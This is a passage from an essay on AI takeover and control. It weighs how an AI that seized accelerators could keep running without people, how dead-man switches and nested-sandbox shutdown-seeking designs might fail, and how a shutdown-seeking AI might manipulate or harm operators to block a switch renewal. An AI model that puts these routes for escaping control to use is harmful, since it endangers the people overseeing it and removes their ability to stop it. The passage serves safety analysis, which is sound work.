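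A reader commenting on the essay accepts that an AI would need people for some time, but objects that the essay overlooks obvious ways to reduce the difficulty, such as keeping spare parts. An AI that took over a million accelerators and used 10,000 at a time would have enough replacements for centuries, if the chips survived storage. Electricity would be a more immediate problem, since a data centre's diesel often lasts only a day or so, but a small site with its own solar panels might run much longer. The essay's argument is therefore fairly strong against a sudden attack by an AI that still relies on the ordinary economy, but weaker against one that has had time to prepare.

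Automation would weaken it further. AI Impacts notes that robots as capable as human hands would greatly reduce the AI's risk, though the AI would still have to learn each skill. It might not have to do so in secret, because companies may train AI systems to run power stations and chip factories to save money. The tests that AI Impacts expects people to notice would then be a routine part of business.

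A dead-man switch adds the most protection while people still do the physical work, because it shortens the time that a system can manage without them from days or years to about an hour. It may not replace the system's natural dependence on people as that dependence fades. Robots that could maintain a power station could also wire a bypass around a contactor, and an AI that ran a chip factory could make accelerators without licence checks. The switch could therefore stop working at about the same time as the natural dependence disappears, which would be a common-cause failure.

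### An AI that aims to shut down

Conitzer discusses reversing the coffee argument by giving the AI the goal of being turned off. Its main aim would be to shut down, and its second aim, if it couldn't, would be to do useful work. A system too weak to reach the off-switch would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would reach the switch and stop.

He imagines two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, and the off-switch lies just outside it, within a much stronger outer sandbox. The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI escape. For example, visiting a certain public website could open it, so an AI that gained free access to the internet could shut itself down immediately. Another way out could be to solve puzzles about what other people are thinking, which the AI should be able to do before it became good at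 manipulating people.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) calls shutdown-seeking behaviour a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. An AI may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire, but a shutdown-seeking AI would try to set this one off.

Conitzer acknowledges several risks. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, create other AIs to make sure it stayed off, or delay while it made the world more favourable to its plan. Training might also fail to give it the intended goal. A system that had learned to complete every objective might put off shutting down until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps making major changes to the world in the process. People might also come to depend on an AI that worked well for years and then suddenly found a way to shut itself down.

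He sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

- for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- people test an AI at that weaker level before they try anything stronger;
- that AI escapes and presses the button at once;
- people then stop building stronger ones.

The last assumption seems especially doubtful. After a shutdown, a company would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, much as OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, and its competitors might do the same.

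Soares and colleagues also objected that a system with a reason to shut down has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious. A dead-man switch would probably make it worse, because the AI would no longer need to keep people alive and persuade them to press a button. It would only have to prevent a renewal, which it could do by frightening the operator, cutting the link or harming the person who renews. It would therefore have a reason to get rid of people. An owner who gave an AI the goal of shutting down would need to give it an off-switch that is easier for it to reach than the operator is.
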